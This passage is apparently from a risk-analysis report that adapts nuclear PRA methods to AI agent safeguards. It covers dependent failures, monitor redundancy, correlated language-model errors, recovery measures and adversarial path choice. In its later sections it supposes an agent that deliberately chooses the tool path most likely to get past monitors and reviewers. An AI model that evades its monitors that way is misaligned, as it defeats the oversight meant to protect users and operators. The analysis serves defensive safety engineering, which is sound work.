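Each formula is a weighted average of *N* and certain failure. Low dependence is equivalent to a one in 20 chance that the earlier failure makes the later one certain. For moderate dependence the chance is one in seven, and for high dependence it is one in two.

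The adjustment matters most for actions that seem very reliable. With low dependence, a failure probability of 0.001 becomes 0.051, about 50 times as high, while the company's 0.2 rises only to 0.24. If the analyst assumes even low dependence, no later action can have a failure probability below 0.05.

In SPAR-H, analysts choose the level of dependence by considering whether the same people perform both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether any new cue appears between them. A second team would depend less on the monitor if it learned of the problem from a customer than if it looked at the same dashboard. If the monitor's alert is the team's only cue, the dependence is complete, and the severe outcome occurs 0.01 times a year. This agrees with the rule that an action without a cue gets no credit.

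Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for pairs of human tasks, and analysts choose the levels by judgement. Applying the formulas to an automated monitor and a human team goes beyond their intended use, so the company should replace them with results from its drills as soon as it can. Safeguards can also share technical causes of failure, which need a separate analysis.

### How the NRC credits portable equipment

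After the Fukushima accident, American reactor owners bought portable pumps and generators that operators can connect if the installed equipment fails. The programme is called FLEX, short for Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies. The portable equipment reduces risk, but the nuclear industry and the NRC have disagreed about how much credit to give it.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wrote guidance on crediting the portable equipment. The NRC has not endorsed it, although its staff published comments in 2017 and updated them in 2022. In the 2017 comments, the staff wanted risk assessments to account for uncertainty in the equipment's failure rates. Portable equipment had a short operating record, and a pump that operators must tow across a site may be less reliable than one bolted to the floor.

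The other issue was how reliably people could set up the equipment. Many workers may need to coordinate over several hours to clear debris, move heavy machinery and lay hoses. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepted that existing methods for estimating human error, which mostly describe control-room work, did not directly cover such actions. The NRC staff asked plants to submit their error probabilities for these actions for review until better methods were available.

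For incident analysis, the NRC lets its analysts decide whether to credit the equipment and gives them a list of things to consider. They check that operators would recognise the need for it, that tests or engineering analysis show it would work throughout the accident, and that there is time to spare. They also look for single parts whose failure would defeat the whole plan. For example, a plant might have several portable pumps but only one suction hose that fits them. If that hose fails and there is no spare, the analysts give no credit for the extra pumps.

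Analysts measuring how much a fault increased the risk must also credit the equipment consistently. If the equipment would help both with and without the fault, the NRC requires them to include it in both calculations. Including it only in the calculation with the fault would make the increase in risk look too small. If a backup would help with both versions of a model, an AI company comparing them should likewise include it in both calculations.

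Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, tested how much the disputed numbers matter. They studied a two-reactor plant and calculated the frequency of core damage in one reactor while it was shut down, leaving out external hazards such as earthquakes. They gave FLEX a failure probability of 0.3, which they chose by expert judgement. They gave the same value to a backup action, keeping a steam-driven pump running without electricity if FLEX failed. Then they varied the numbers:

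| Failure probability of FLEX | Core damage per million years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 13 | – |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 61% |
| 0 (perfect) | 4.3 | 66% |

In the 0.5 and perfect cases, Wood and colleagues changed the backup action's failure probability to match.

A third of the risk would remain even if the equipment worked perfectly, because FLEX helps almost entirely with accidents in which the plant loses outside power. It reduced the frequency of core damage from those accidents by 72 percent and hardly changed the rest. Accidents in which operators drain too much water from the reactor before refuelling were no more frequent than before, but their share of the total rose from 10 percent to 19 percent.

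Wood and colleagues concluded that a more detailed estimate of the FLEX failure probability would add very little to their project, but that decisions about a particular incident might need one. The need for detail also depends on the purpose of the calculation. Whether FLEX is worthwhile has the same answer across the whole table, but checking the plant against a limit of six core damage events per million years would require knowing whether the failure probability is 0.1 or 0.3.

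### Recovery options for AI

An AI company could apply the same conditions to its own measures. The quickest measure is stopping a run, which may take only seconds once someone decides to do it. The cue is likely to be the weak point, because nobody stops a run that looks normal, and in AISI's July incident days passed before anyone noticed. Stopping the agent may also leave its earlier actions in progress. For example, a deletion it scheduled for midnight will still happen unless someone cancels it. The company should give full credit for stopping a run only if its procedure covers everything the run has started, including other agents.

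Revoking credentials cuts the agent off from other systems, but only if the company knows which credentials the agent has. Revocation may also take effect slowly. If the agent's existing access lasts for an hour after the team revokes its credentials, the team has 3.6 hours instead of 4.6, and the team's failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

Withdrawing a model, or rolling it back to an earlier version, mainly prevents future out-of-scope actions. Its effect should therefore be counted mostly in the frequency of the initiating event, and counting it again as a recovery action would give credit twice. Withdrawal or rollback can stop a scenario already in progress if the model is still causing the harm, such as when hundreds of agents are repeating the same mistake. The company then needs an earlier version that still works with its current software, and someone on duty with the authority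 to take a profitable product offline. The response time includes any wait for executives to meet and decide.

Patching victims' systems depends on people outside the company. Suppose an agent spreads faulty code to 300 businesses, and each will lose $5 million unless it installs a patch in time. At least 100 must do so to keep total losses from exceeding $1 billion. If each business independently has a 40 percent chance of patching in time, the probability that losses exceed $1 billion is under 1 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, that probability is about 88 percent. An error of ten percentage points in the estimated patching rate could therefore mean that a safeguard expected to work almost every time usually fails. The businesses also may not act independently, since they could all be waiting for the same supplier.

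If an AI system contributes to a disease outbreak, the credit given to the public-health response depends heavily on how the analyst has defined the severe outcome. Suppose doctors detect the outbreak when two people are seriously ill, and the number doubles every four days. It will pass 50 in about 19 days. If the severe outcome is defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a response that takes three weeks to slow the spread gets no credit for preventing it. The same response could get substantial credit if the threshold were 10,000, which the outbreak would not reach for about seven weeks.

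Some of these measures stop working if someone outside the company copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on machines the company can't access. The same is true when a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Measure | While the company controls the model | After someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
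| Stopping a run | Credit if it also stops what the run started | None for the copy |
| Revoking credentials | Credit for the systems they open | Credit only for the same systems |
| Withdrawing or rolling back the model | Limited credit for harm in progress | None for the copy |
| Patching victims' systems | Credit if enough victims act in time | Unchanged, but attacks may continue |
| Public-health response | Credit if it acts before the threshold | Unchanged |

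A measure can get credit for recovery only if the harm is reversible. A backup can restore deleted records, but no response can make leaked medical records private again or bring back people who have died. Analysts can still credit a measure for preventing further harm. If an agent would leak a million records at a steady rate over ten hours, stopping it after two hours protects about 800,000 of them, and the response should get credit only for those.

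### How mitigation moves probability between end states

In the company's tree, all three earlier safeguards fail 0.02 times a year. These cases end in lesser harm if the affected parties respond successfully (0.018 a year) and in the severe outcome if they don't (0.002 a year). If better backup suppliers cut the probability that this response fails from 0.1 to 0.05, the frequency of the severe outcome would fall to 0.001, but lesser harm would rise to 0.019, leaving the total at 0.02.

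Halving the response team's failure probability would also reduce the frequency of the severe outcome to 0.001 a year, and would halve the frequency of lesser harm to 0.009 a year. An analyst who reports only the severe outcome would rate the two improvements equally. Suppose lesser harm costs $100 million on average and a severe outcome costs $2 billion. The expected loss is then $5.8 million a year in the original tree, $3.9 million with better backup suppliers and $2.9 million with a better response team.

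Wood and colleagues found similar shifts after core damage, when the main concern is how much radioactive material escapes. They added three kinds of late action, such as controlling the pressure in the containment building, and assumed each had a failure probability of 0.1. Together, these actions reduced the frequency of large releases by 56 percent. They did not reduce the frequency of large early releases, which happen before anyone could complete the actions.

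A measure that helps in one accident can make another worse. In a further test, Wood and colleagues assumed that operators would try to open a vent in the containment building, with a 0.7 chance of success. The frequency of releases through a small opening rose about sevenfold. In some of these cases, the building would otherwise have ruptured, so venting could reduce the release. In others, the building would have stayed intact, and venting let out material that it would have contained. The total frequency of large releases rose because many of the vented releases met the definition of large.

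The company could face the same trade-off if its response team can stop an agent only by shutting down the whole billing platform for a day. The tree records 0.08 successful responses a year as "no harm", but customers would lose a day's business each time. Counting those responses as lesser harm would raise its frequency from 0.018 to 0.098 a year. If the team also shut the platform down for ten false alarms a year, the outages would far outnumber the harmful outcomes in the tree. The company would have to add the false-alarm outages separately, because the tree starts only when an agent has gone out of scope.

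## Safeguards that fail together

A response team deserves little credit if its only alert comes from the monitor that has just failed. Automated safeguards can also depend on each other, which makes adding more of them less effective than it appears. Suppose the company installs a second copy of its monitor, so that an out-of-scope action gets through only if both copies miss it, and each copy misses 10 percent of these actions. If the copies fail independently, both miss an action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the frequency of the severe outcome falls from 0.002 to 0.0002 a year. If they always miss the same actions, the frequency stays at 0.002 a year.

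A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities leaves such failures out, so the estimated chance that all the safeguards fail is too low. This mistake is easy to make in AI assessments. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining probabilities in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) often depend on a doubtful assumption of independence.

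### What safeguards can share

The company's monitor and containment could fail together for several reasons:

- **Shared component:** both look up the agent's permissions in one database, and the database goes down.
- **Shared environment:** a surge in traffic overloads the servers that run both.
- **Shared design error:** engineers built both from the same description of the agent's scope, which left out a type of action.
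- **Shared information:** both rely on the agent's activity log, which records a deletion as a routine update.

When two safeguards rely on the same log, a false record can make both fail even though each works as designed. This shared dependence is easy to overlook because testing each safeguard separately with accurate logs would not reveal it.

Analysts can include a shared component directly in the fault trees, using the same name wherever it appears. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for a digital control system whose failure would disable several other systems at a nuclear plant. It distinguishes this from redundant copies of the control software failing for the same reason. Analysts seldom know enough to include every cause of that second kind in the tree, so they estimate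 the share of failures that such causes produce. That estimate has to exclude any cause already in the tree, which would otherwise be counted twice.

### Beta and alpha factors

The simplest way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each safeguard's failure probability, *Q*, into a shared part and an independent part. The fraction β is the share of one safeguard's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other. For two safeguards with the same *Q*,

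$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \bigl[(1 - \beta)\,Q\bigr]^2$$

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If half of the monitor's failures are shared, the result is 0.05 + 0.05², or about 0.053. The second copy then reduces the frequency of the severe outcome only to about 0.001 a year, five times the figure for independent copies.

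| Shared fraction β | Probability that both monitors miss | Severe outcomes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

With β at 0.5, a third copy would reduce the joint probability only from 0.0525 to 0.0501, because the probability cannot fall below β*Q* however many copies are added. A value of 0.5 may even be too low for exact copies, since two copies of one model given the same log will usually produce the same verdict, apart from random variation in their output.

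A small fraction of shared failures matters more when safeguards are reliable. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent. If the shared fraction, β, is 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard in the group. In a group of three, a cause might defeat two and leave the third working. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, has a separate number for each case:

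$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}$$

where *m* is the number of safeguards in the group and *n_k* is the number of failure events that defeated exactly *k* of them. Suppose a group of three monitors has had 100 failure events, of which 90 defeated one monitor, six defeated two and four defeated all three. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Those events contain 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 individual failures, and 12 of these happened when all three monitors failed. If each monitor misses 10 percent of actions, a shared cause defeats all three with probability 0.1 × 12/114, or about 0.011. A beta-factor calculation that treated all 24 shared failures as failures of the whole group would give 0.021.

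Ma and colleagues also describe alpha factors for separate causes. When a motor-driven pump fails to start, the estimated probability that exactly two pumps have failed is about 1.1 percent over all causes, but 3.5 percent for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. The separate figures are useful after an incident, when analysts know the cause and want to exclude the others. The estimates also vary by type of equipment. Before the latest data were added, the estimates for strainers were two to three times the general ones, while those for pumps were 40 to 70 percent lower. An AI company that used one beta factor for every pair of safeguards would miss differences of this size.

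Common-cause models can also overstate the risk. The NRC groups components that are usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and the choice of group affects the result. NRC staff have worried about taking figures for equipment within one reactor and applying them to equipment spread across two neighbouring reactors, where the shared causes are probably weaker. An AI company would face a similar choice about whether to group two monitors that come from different suppliers but read the same log.

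### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The aircraft engineers' idea of having separate teams write the same program is called N-version programming. The computer runs the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests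 and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable, failing 0.07 percent of the tests on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

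The programmers' similar training doesn't explain it well either, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points form a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as at zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

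These joint failures were still rare. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another version chosen at random failed on the same test less than 2 percent of the time. Even this small overlap removed most of the expected benefit of majority voting. A majority vote among three versions failed with an average probability of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for a single version, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 18. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600.

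Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that the programmers had followed no strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for statistical independence. In one, the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code, but versions can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, so poor quality was an unconvincing explanation for their results.

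One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the versions make the same error, so cases where they make different errors should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that needs an answer and doesn't get one has still failed. The objection hardly applies to the company's monitors, because each monitor can only halt an action or allow it, so two monitors that miss the same action give the same wrong answer.

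A second experiment is better evidence than either side's arguments. David Eckhardt of NASA led the study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and his group included John Kelly, one of the critics. They tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the average failure rate was 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three. Extra versions helped in both experiments, but by less than independence would predict.

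Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Their programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. Professionals might share fewer faults, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

### How often language models make the same errors

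Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. The extra versions would add little reliability if the models all made the same mistakes.

The largest of the recent studies suggests that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how a second set of 71 models answered 14,042. When two models in the larger set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In the smaller set the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. Errors were also correlated when 20 models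 rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

These percentages measure how similar the errors are on questions that both models got wrong. They don't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, so 0.6 would be the wrong quantity to put into the beta-factor formula.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when estimating the probabilities of events in 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the figures are not directly comparable. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely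 is wrong in the same direction.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

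Instead of taking a majority vote, the company could halt an action if any monitor objects. A harmful action would then get through only if every monitor missed it. In the law test, all 15 models were wrong together on 1.6 percent of questions, while the best model alone was wrong on 9.5 percent. That is about a sixfold improvement, which is modest for 14 extra models. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently objected to 2 percent of harmless actions, the company would halt about 26 percent of them.

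### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues examined a task similar to monitoring AI agents, though none of these studies tested models as monitors of agents. They used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. The marking model tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overestimation was particularly strong for models from the same provider or with the same architecture. The marking model underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. A monitor weaker than the agent might similarly halt many legitimate actions.

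The agent and its monitor can therefore share errors, even if there is only one monitor. If the agent goes out of scope because it misreads an ambiguous instruction, a monitor built on a related model may misread the instruction the same way and approve the action. If the monitor misses 10 percent of test actions that employees invented, but 30 percent of actions the agent actually took by mistake, the tree should use 0.3 for the miss rate. The severe outcome would then occur 0.006 times a year instead of 0.002. The company should include the agent's own past mistakes in the tests.

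Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Suppose an upgrade halves each monitor's miss rate to 0.05 but raises β from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that both monitors miss falls from 0.053 to 0.040, but it would have fallen to 0.026 if β had stayed at 0.5.

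### Making safeguards fail differently

Buying the second monitor from another company may do little to stop the two from failing together. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, two models that shared neither a company nor an architecture gave the same wrong answer at a rate of around 40 percent. Coming from the same company raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Different training data might help more, though a buyer often can't find out what data a model was trained on. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The buyer should compare the monitors' errors directly before assuming that different brands will behave differently.

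A check that doesn't use AI is more likely to fail for different reasons. For example, a simple program could compare each action with a list of permitted ones. It doesn't read instructions, so it can't misread them, but it will miss any harmful action that somebody put on the list by mistake. Suppose it misses 30 percent of out-of-scope actions, three times as many as the monitor. If the two fail independently, both miss an action with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is better than the 0.053 from a second copy of the monitor. If they don't fail independently, the simple check is still better as long as it stops more than about 48 percent of the actions that the monitor misses.

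Even very different safeguards can depend on the same log. The company could give the simple check a separate record, taken from the database that the agent changes, rather than from the agent's activity log. Human reviewers also need access to the original record, because a reviewer who sees only the monitor's summary will probably repeat any mistake the monitor made.

Dividing the work among different engineers helps for a similar reason. If one engineer writes the description of the agent's scope, configures both safeguards and designs the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all of them. A second engineer working from the same description would still miss anything it left out, so someone should also check the description against what the agent can do.

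Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for failures that could affect several parts and changing the design to remove them. The company can do the same with its list of shared causes. This protects mainly against accidents, and less against an attacker or an agent that searches for a way past every safeguard.

### Estimating the shared fraction from few failures

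Common-cause failures are hard to count because they are a small fraction of failures that are already rare. Ma and colleagues report that such events at American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which leaves so little data that they think analysts may need a new method. At the company, only two actions a year get past the first monitor. Even if a second monitor also missed half of those, there would be only about one joint miss a year.

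The company can learn more by testing each monitor on every action the other missed, and it can stage actions to get more cases. Suppose the first monitor misses 20 of 200 staged actions, and the second misses ten of those 20. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that the second monitor misses an action the first has missed is about 0.5, with a 90 percent range of roughly 0.33 to 0.67. The analyst can put this conditional probability into the event tree instead of using a beta factor. If the other numbers are right, the severe outcome then has a frequency of between 0.0007 and 0.0013 a year.

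Establishing an upper bound of 0.1 on this conditional probability would require the second monitor to catch 29 out of 29 actions that the first monitor missed. If the first monitor misses 10 percent of staged actions, collecting 29 misses takes about 290 of them, which is feasible. Waiting for 29 real misses would take almost 15 years.

Sometimes the company can't replay a failure, for example because nobody saved the log. Nuclear analysts handle unclear cases by counting fractions of an event. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that a fault would have disabled both pumps, they count 0.3 of a shared failure and 0.7 of a single one. This uses more of the evidence than discarding the case, but it makes the estimate depend on the analysts' judgement.

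Replays and staged actions mostly reveal shared design errors and shared information. They won't show what happens when the permissions database goes down unless the company includes an outage in the tests. Suppose an outage disables both monitors during 1 percent of out-of-scope actions. The joint probability then rises from the earlier 0.053 to about 0.062. The company would miss this increase if it based its estimate only on tests of a working system.

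Tests of a few hundred actions can distinguish a shared fraction of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but they can't show that safeguards that almost never fail are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also considered subjective arguments too weak to establish independence.

Before it has test results, the company can at least try a low and a high value for β. The second monitor reduces the severe outcome to about once in 2,800 years if β is 0.1, and to about once in 550 years if β is 0.9. If the company wanted the outcome to happen less than once in 1,000 years, it would have to measure the overlap before relying on the second monitor.

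## Failures that respond to the safeguards

Engineers can strengthen one part of a plant without making a pump elsewhere break down more often, because a pump doesn't choose when to fail. But an attacker may respond to a stronger safeguard by taking another path, and an AI system pursuing a goal against its instructions might do the same. Ordinary event trees leave out this response because analysts fix the probability of each branch in advance.

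### Random choice and best choice

Suppose a bank's AI agent could cause a severe outcome through any of three tools. An out-of-scope action gets past all the safeguards with probability 0.01 if it goes through the payments tool, 0.005 through the email tool and 0.0001 through the reporting tool. These numbers are also invented.

If the agent goes out of scope by mistake and is equally likely to use each tool, the probability of a severe outcome is the average of the three, about 0.005. If it picks the tool most likely to work, the probability is 0.01. In general,

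$$P_{\text{random}} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad P_{\text{best}} = \max_i v_i$$

where *v_i* is the probability of success on path *i* and *w_i* is the probability that the agent takes that path. The two assumptions give different values for the same improvement:

| Change to the safeguards | Random choice | Reduction | Best choice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Payments path cut to 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 66% | 0.005 | 50% |
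| Email path cut to 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 32% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Both cut to 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.0001 | 99% |

Strengthening the payments path helps less against an agent that chooses its path than against mistakes, because the agent can switch to email. Strengthening only the email path removes a third of the risk from mistakes but none of the risk from an agent that would have used the payments tool.

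Even 0.01 is too low if the agent can try more than once. If it makes one independent attempt through each tool, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.015.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used PRA to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack using each one, and cited reactor studies as the basis for its method. Its event tree had 17 stages. Some were decisions by the terrorists, such as which target to attack, and others were chances for the authorities to stop them. Experts estimated a probability for every outcome at every stage, including the terrorists' decisions.

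A committee of the US National Research Council objected to this treatment in a 2008 review. Its technical criticisms appear in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The committee argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of a terrorist's decision, which DHS had instead made an input. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than they had thought, DHS's estimate of the deaths would change, but not its estimate of how likely terrorists were to choose that agent. Fixed probabilities also could not represent terrorists who watch American defences and change their plans.

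The committee recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who try to achieve their aims despite the defences. It said this would give a conservative estimate of the risk without requiring predictions of what terrorists will do.

The committee also criticised DHS's treatment of repeated attacks. Suppose a first attack succeeds, each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the attackers continue until one fails. The expected number of successes, including the first, is then 1/(1 − λ), which is ten for λ = 0.9. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and its contractor's proposed replacement gave 91. The committee doubted that even a correct formula would be much use, because any attack the authorities detected would change all the probabilities in the tree.

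In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) acknowledged only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. On the main point, it said that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the estimates already allowed for an intelligent adversary. DHS also objected that the committee's alternative amounted to planning for the worst case, since it assumed that terrorists always know which choices will do the most harm. The US government could not always predict this with its own models. A realistic version would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had such data.

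Two years later, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of PRA. They accepted that terrorists may adapt and that game theory could help. But they argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that probabilities about terrorists are not fundamentally different in this respect from probabilities about machines. As a first indicator of risk, they supported the formula

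$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

The three factors are usually called threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) had already argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods built on this formula can be a poor guide to spending on defences, partly because the factors can depend on each other. Suppose a warehouse is guarded half the time, and a break-in has a 10 percent chance of success when the guards are there and a 90 percent chance when they are not, which averages to 50 percent. At a second warehouse, the chance is 70 percent at all times. If threats and consequences are equal, an analyst who used the averages would protect the second warehouse. But if burglars wait for the guards to leave, the first is more vulnerable, at 90 percent.

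The multiplication is correct in this example if the analyst uses 90 percent, the probability of success given that burglars choose when to strike. But the analyst has to know how they choose to find that number, and the formula doesn't help with that.

DHS's claim that experts can allow for the adversary's intelligence is also partly right. Suppose the bank's experts correctly judge that an agent would almost certainly use the payments tool, and give it a probability of 0.9 and the email tool 0.1. The estimated risk is then 0.0095, close to the true value of 0.01. Now the bank cuts the risk through the payments tool to 0.0001. If the experts keep the same probabilities, their estimate falls by 94 percent, to 0.0006. The true risk falls only to 0.005, because the agent would switch to email. The better the experts predicted the agent's original choice, the more they overestimate the benefit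 of blocking it. To avoid this error, they would have to make new estimates for every defence the bank considered.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell and colleagues with invented examples. Gerald Brown had served on the National Research Council committee, and Steve Bennett, one of Ezell's co-authors, had managed the DHS assessment, so the two papers continued an argument between people who had already taken sides.

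Some of the examples concern attackers who know the defender's estimates. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, publishing the ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, the ranking will prove correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate because the attacker would have followed that too.

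Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In the main example, attack A has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and attack B has a 0.6 chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so B looks like the obvious choice and the obvious one to defend against. But the attacker may be able to investigate before choosing. The expected number of deaths depends on what he can find out:

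| What the attacker can learn first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, Brown and Cox assume that the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work. Across the three rows, the probability that he attempts A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3, and the defender cannot tell which is right without knowing what the attacker can investigate. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, in this case the light defence against both attacks.

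They also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they call off attacks that would fail. Their example doesn't support this very well. When the attacker can investigate both options, the probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, elite and ordinary attackers both did about twice as well with attacks of type Y as with attacks of type X. Elite attackers succeeded in 91 percent of their Y attacks and 50 percent of their X attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10 and 5 percent. But elite attackers had made most of the X attacks and ordinary attackers most of the Y attacks, so X succeeded 46 percent of the time overall and Y only 11 percent, which made X look like the weak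 point. A defence that pushed attackers from X to Y would make each group more successful.

These invented examples prove that fixed probabilities can lead to the wrong defence, but they can't show how often real assessments go wrong. It is less clear how much this affected DHS's ranking. DHS reported that a simpler decision analysis, run in parallel, confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities, but agreement between two of its own methods is little evidence of what terrorists would do.

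Despite criticism of the formula, the field still mostly defines terrorism risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports. Reinhardt and Jha's *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis* still examines the objections to using PRA for deliberate attacks.

### Alternatives to fixed probabilities

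The smallest change to an event tree is to replace some of its chance nodes with decision nodes, where the analyst assumes that the adversary takes whichever branch best serves its aims. The analyst needs to know the adversary's aims, its options and what it believes about each option. In the bank example, the risk is 0.01 if the agent's beliefs are accurate. If the agent wrongly believes that the email tool is the weakest path, the risk is 0.005, and strengthening the payments path does not reduce it. DHS's objection about what terrorists expect therefore applies here too. The result is the same as an ordinary event tree's if all the paths are equally strong, or if the analyst has already given the adversary's choice a probability of 1. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, decision trees and game theory to screening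 shipping containers for radioactive material, and describes significant differences in their assumptions and results.

In an attacker-defender game, the defender's choices are part of the model as well. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's description of a version with two levels: the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best result. If the aim is to make a successful attack as unlikely as possible, this means finding

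$$\min_d \; \max_i \; v_i(d)$$

where *v_i(d)* is the probability of success on path *i* under defence *d*.

In a game model, the best safeguard can be one that would make no sense against random failures. Suppose the bank has one reviewer, who can watch one tool a day and stops every out-of-scope action through it. If the reviewer always watches the payments tool, the agent can use email and succeed with probability 0.005. If the reviewer watches payments on two days out of three and email on the third, in an order the agent can't predict, the agent succeeds with probability 0.0033 through either tool. An analyst who assumed the agent chose tools at random would keep the reviewer on payments permanently, because the agent's average probability of success would then be 0.0017 instead of 0.0023.

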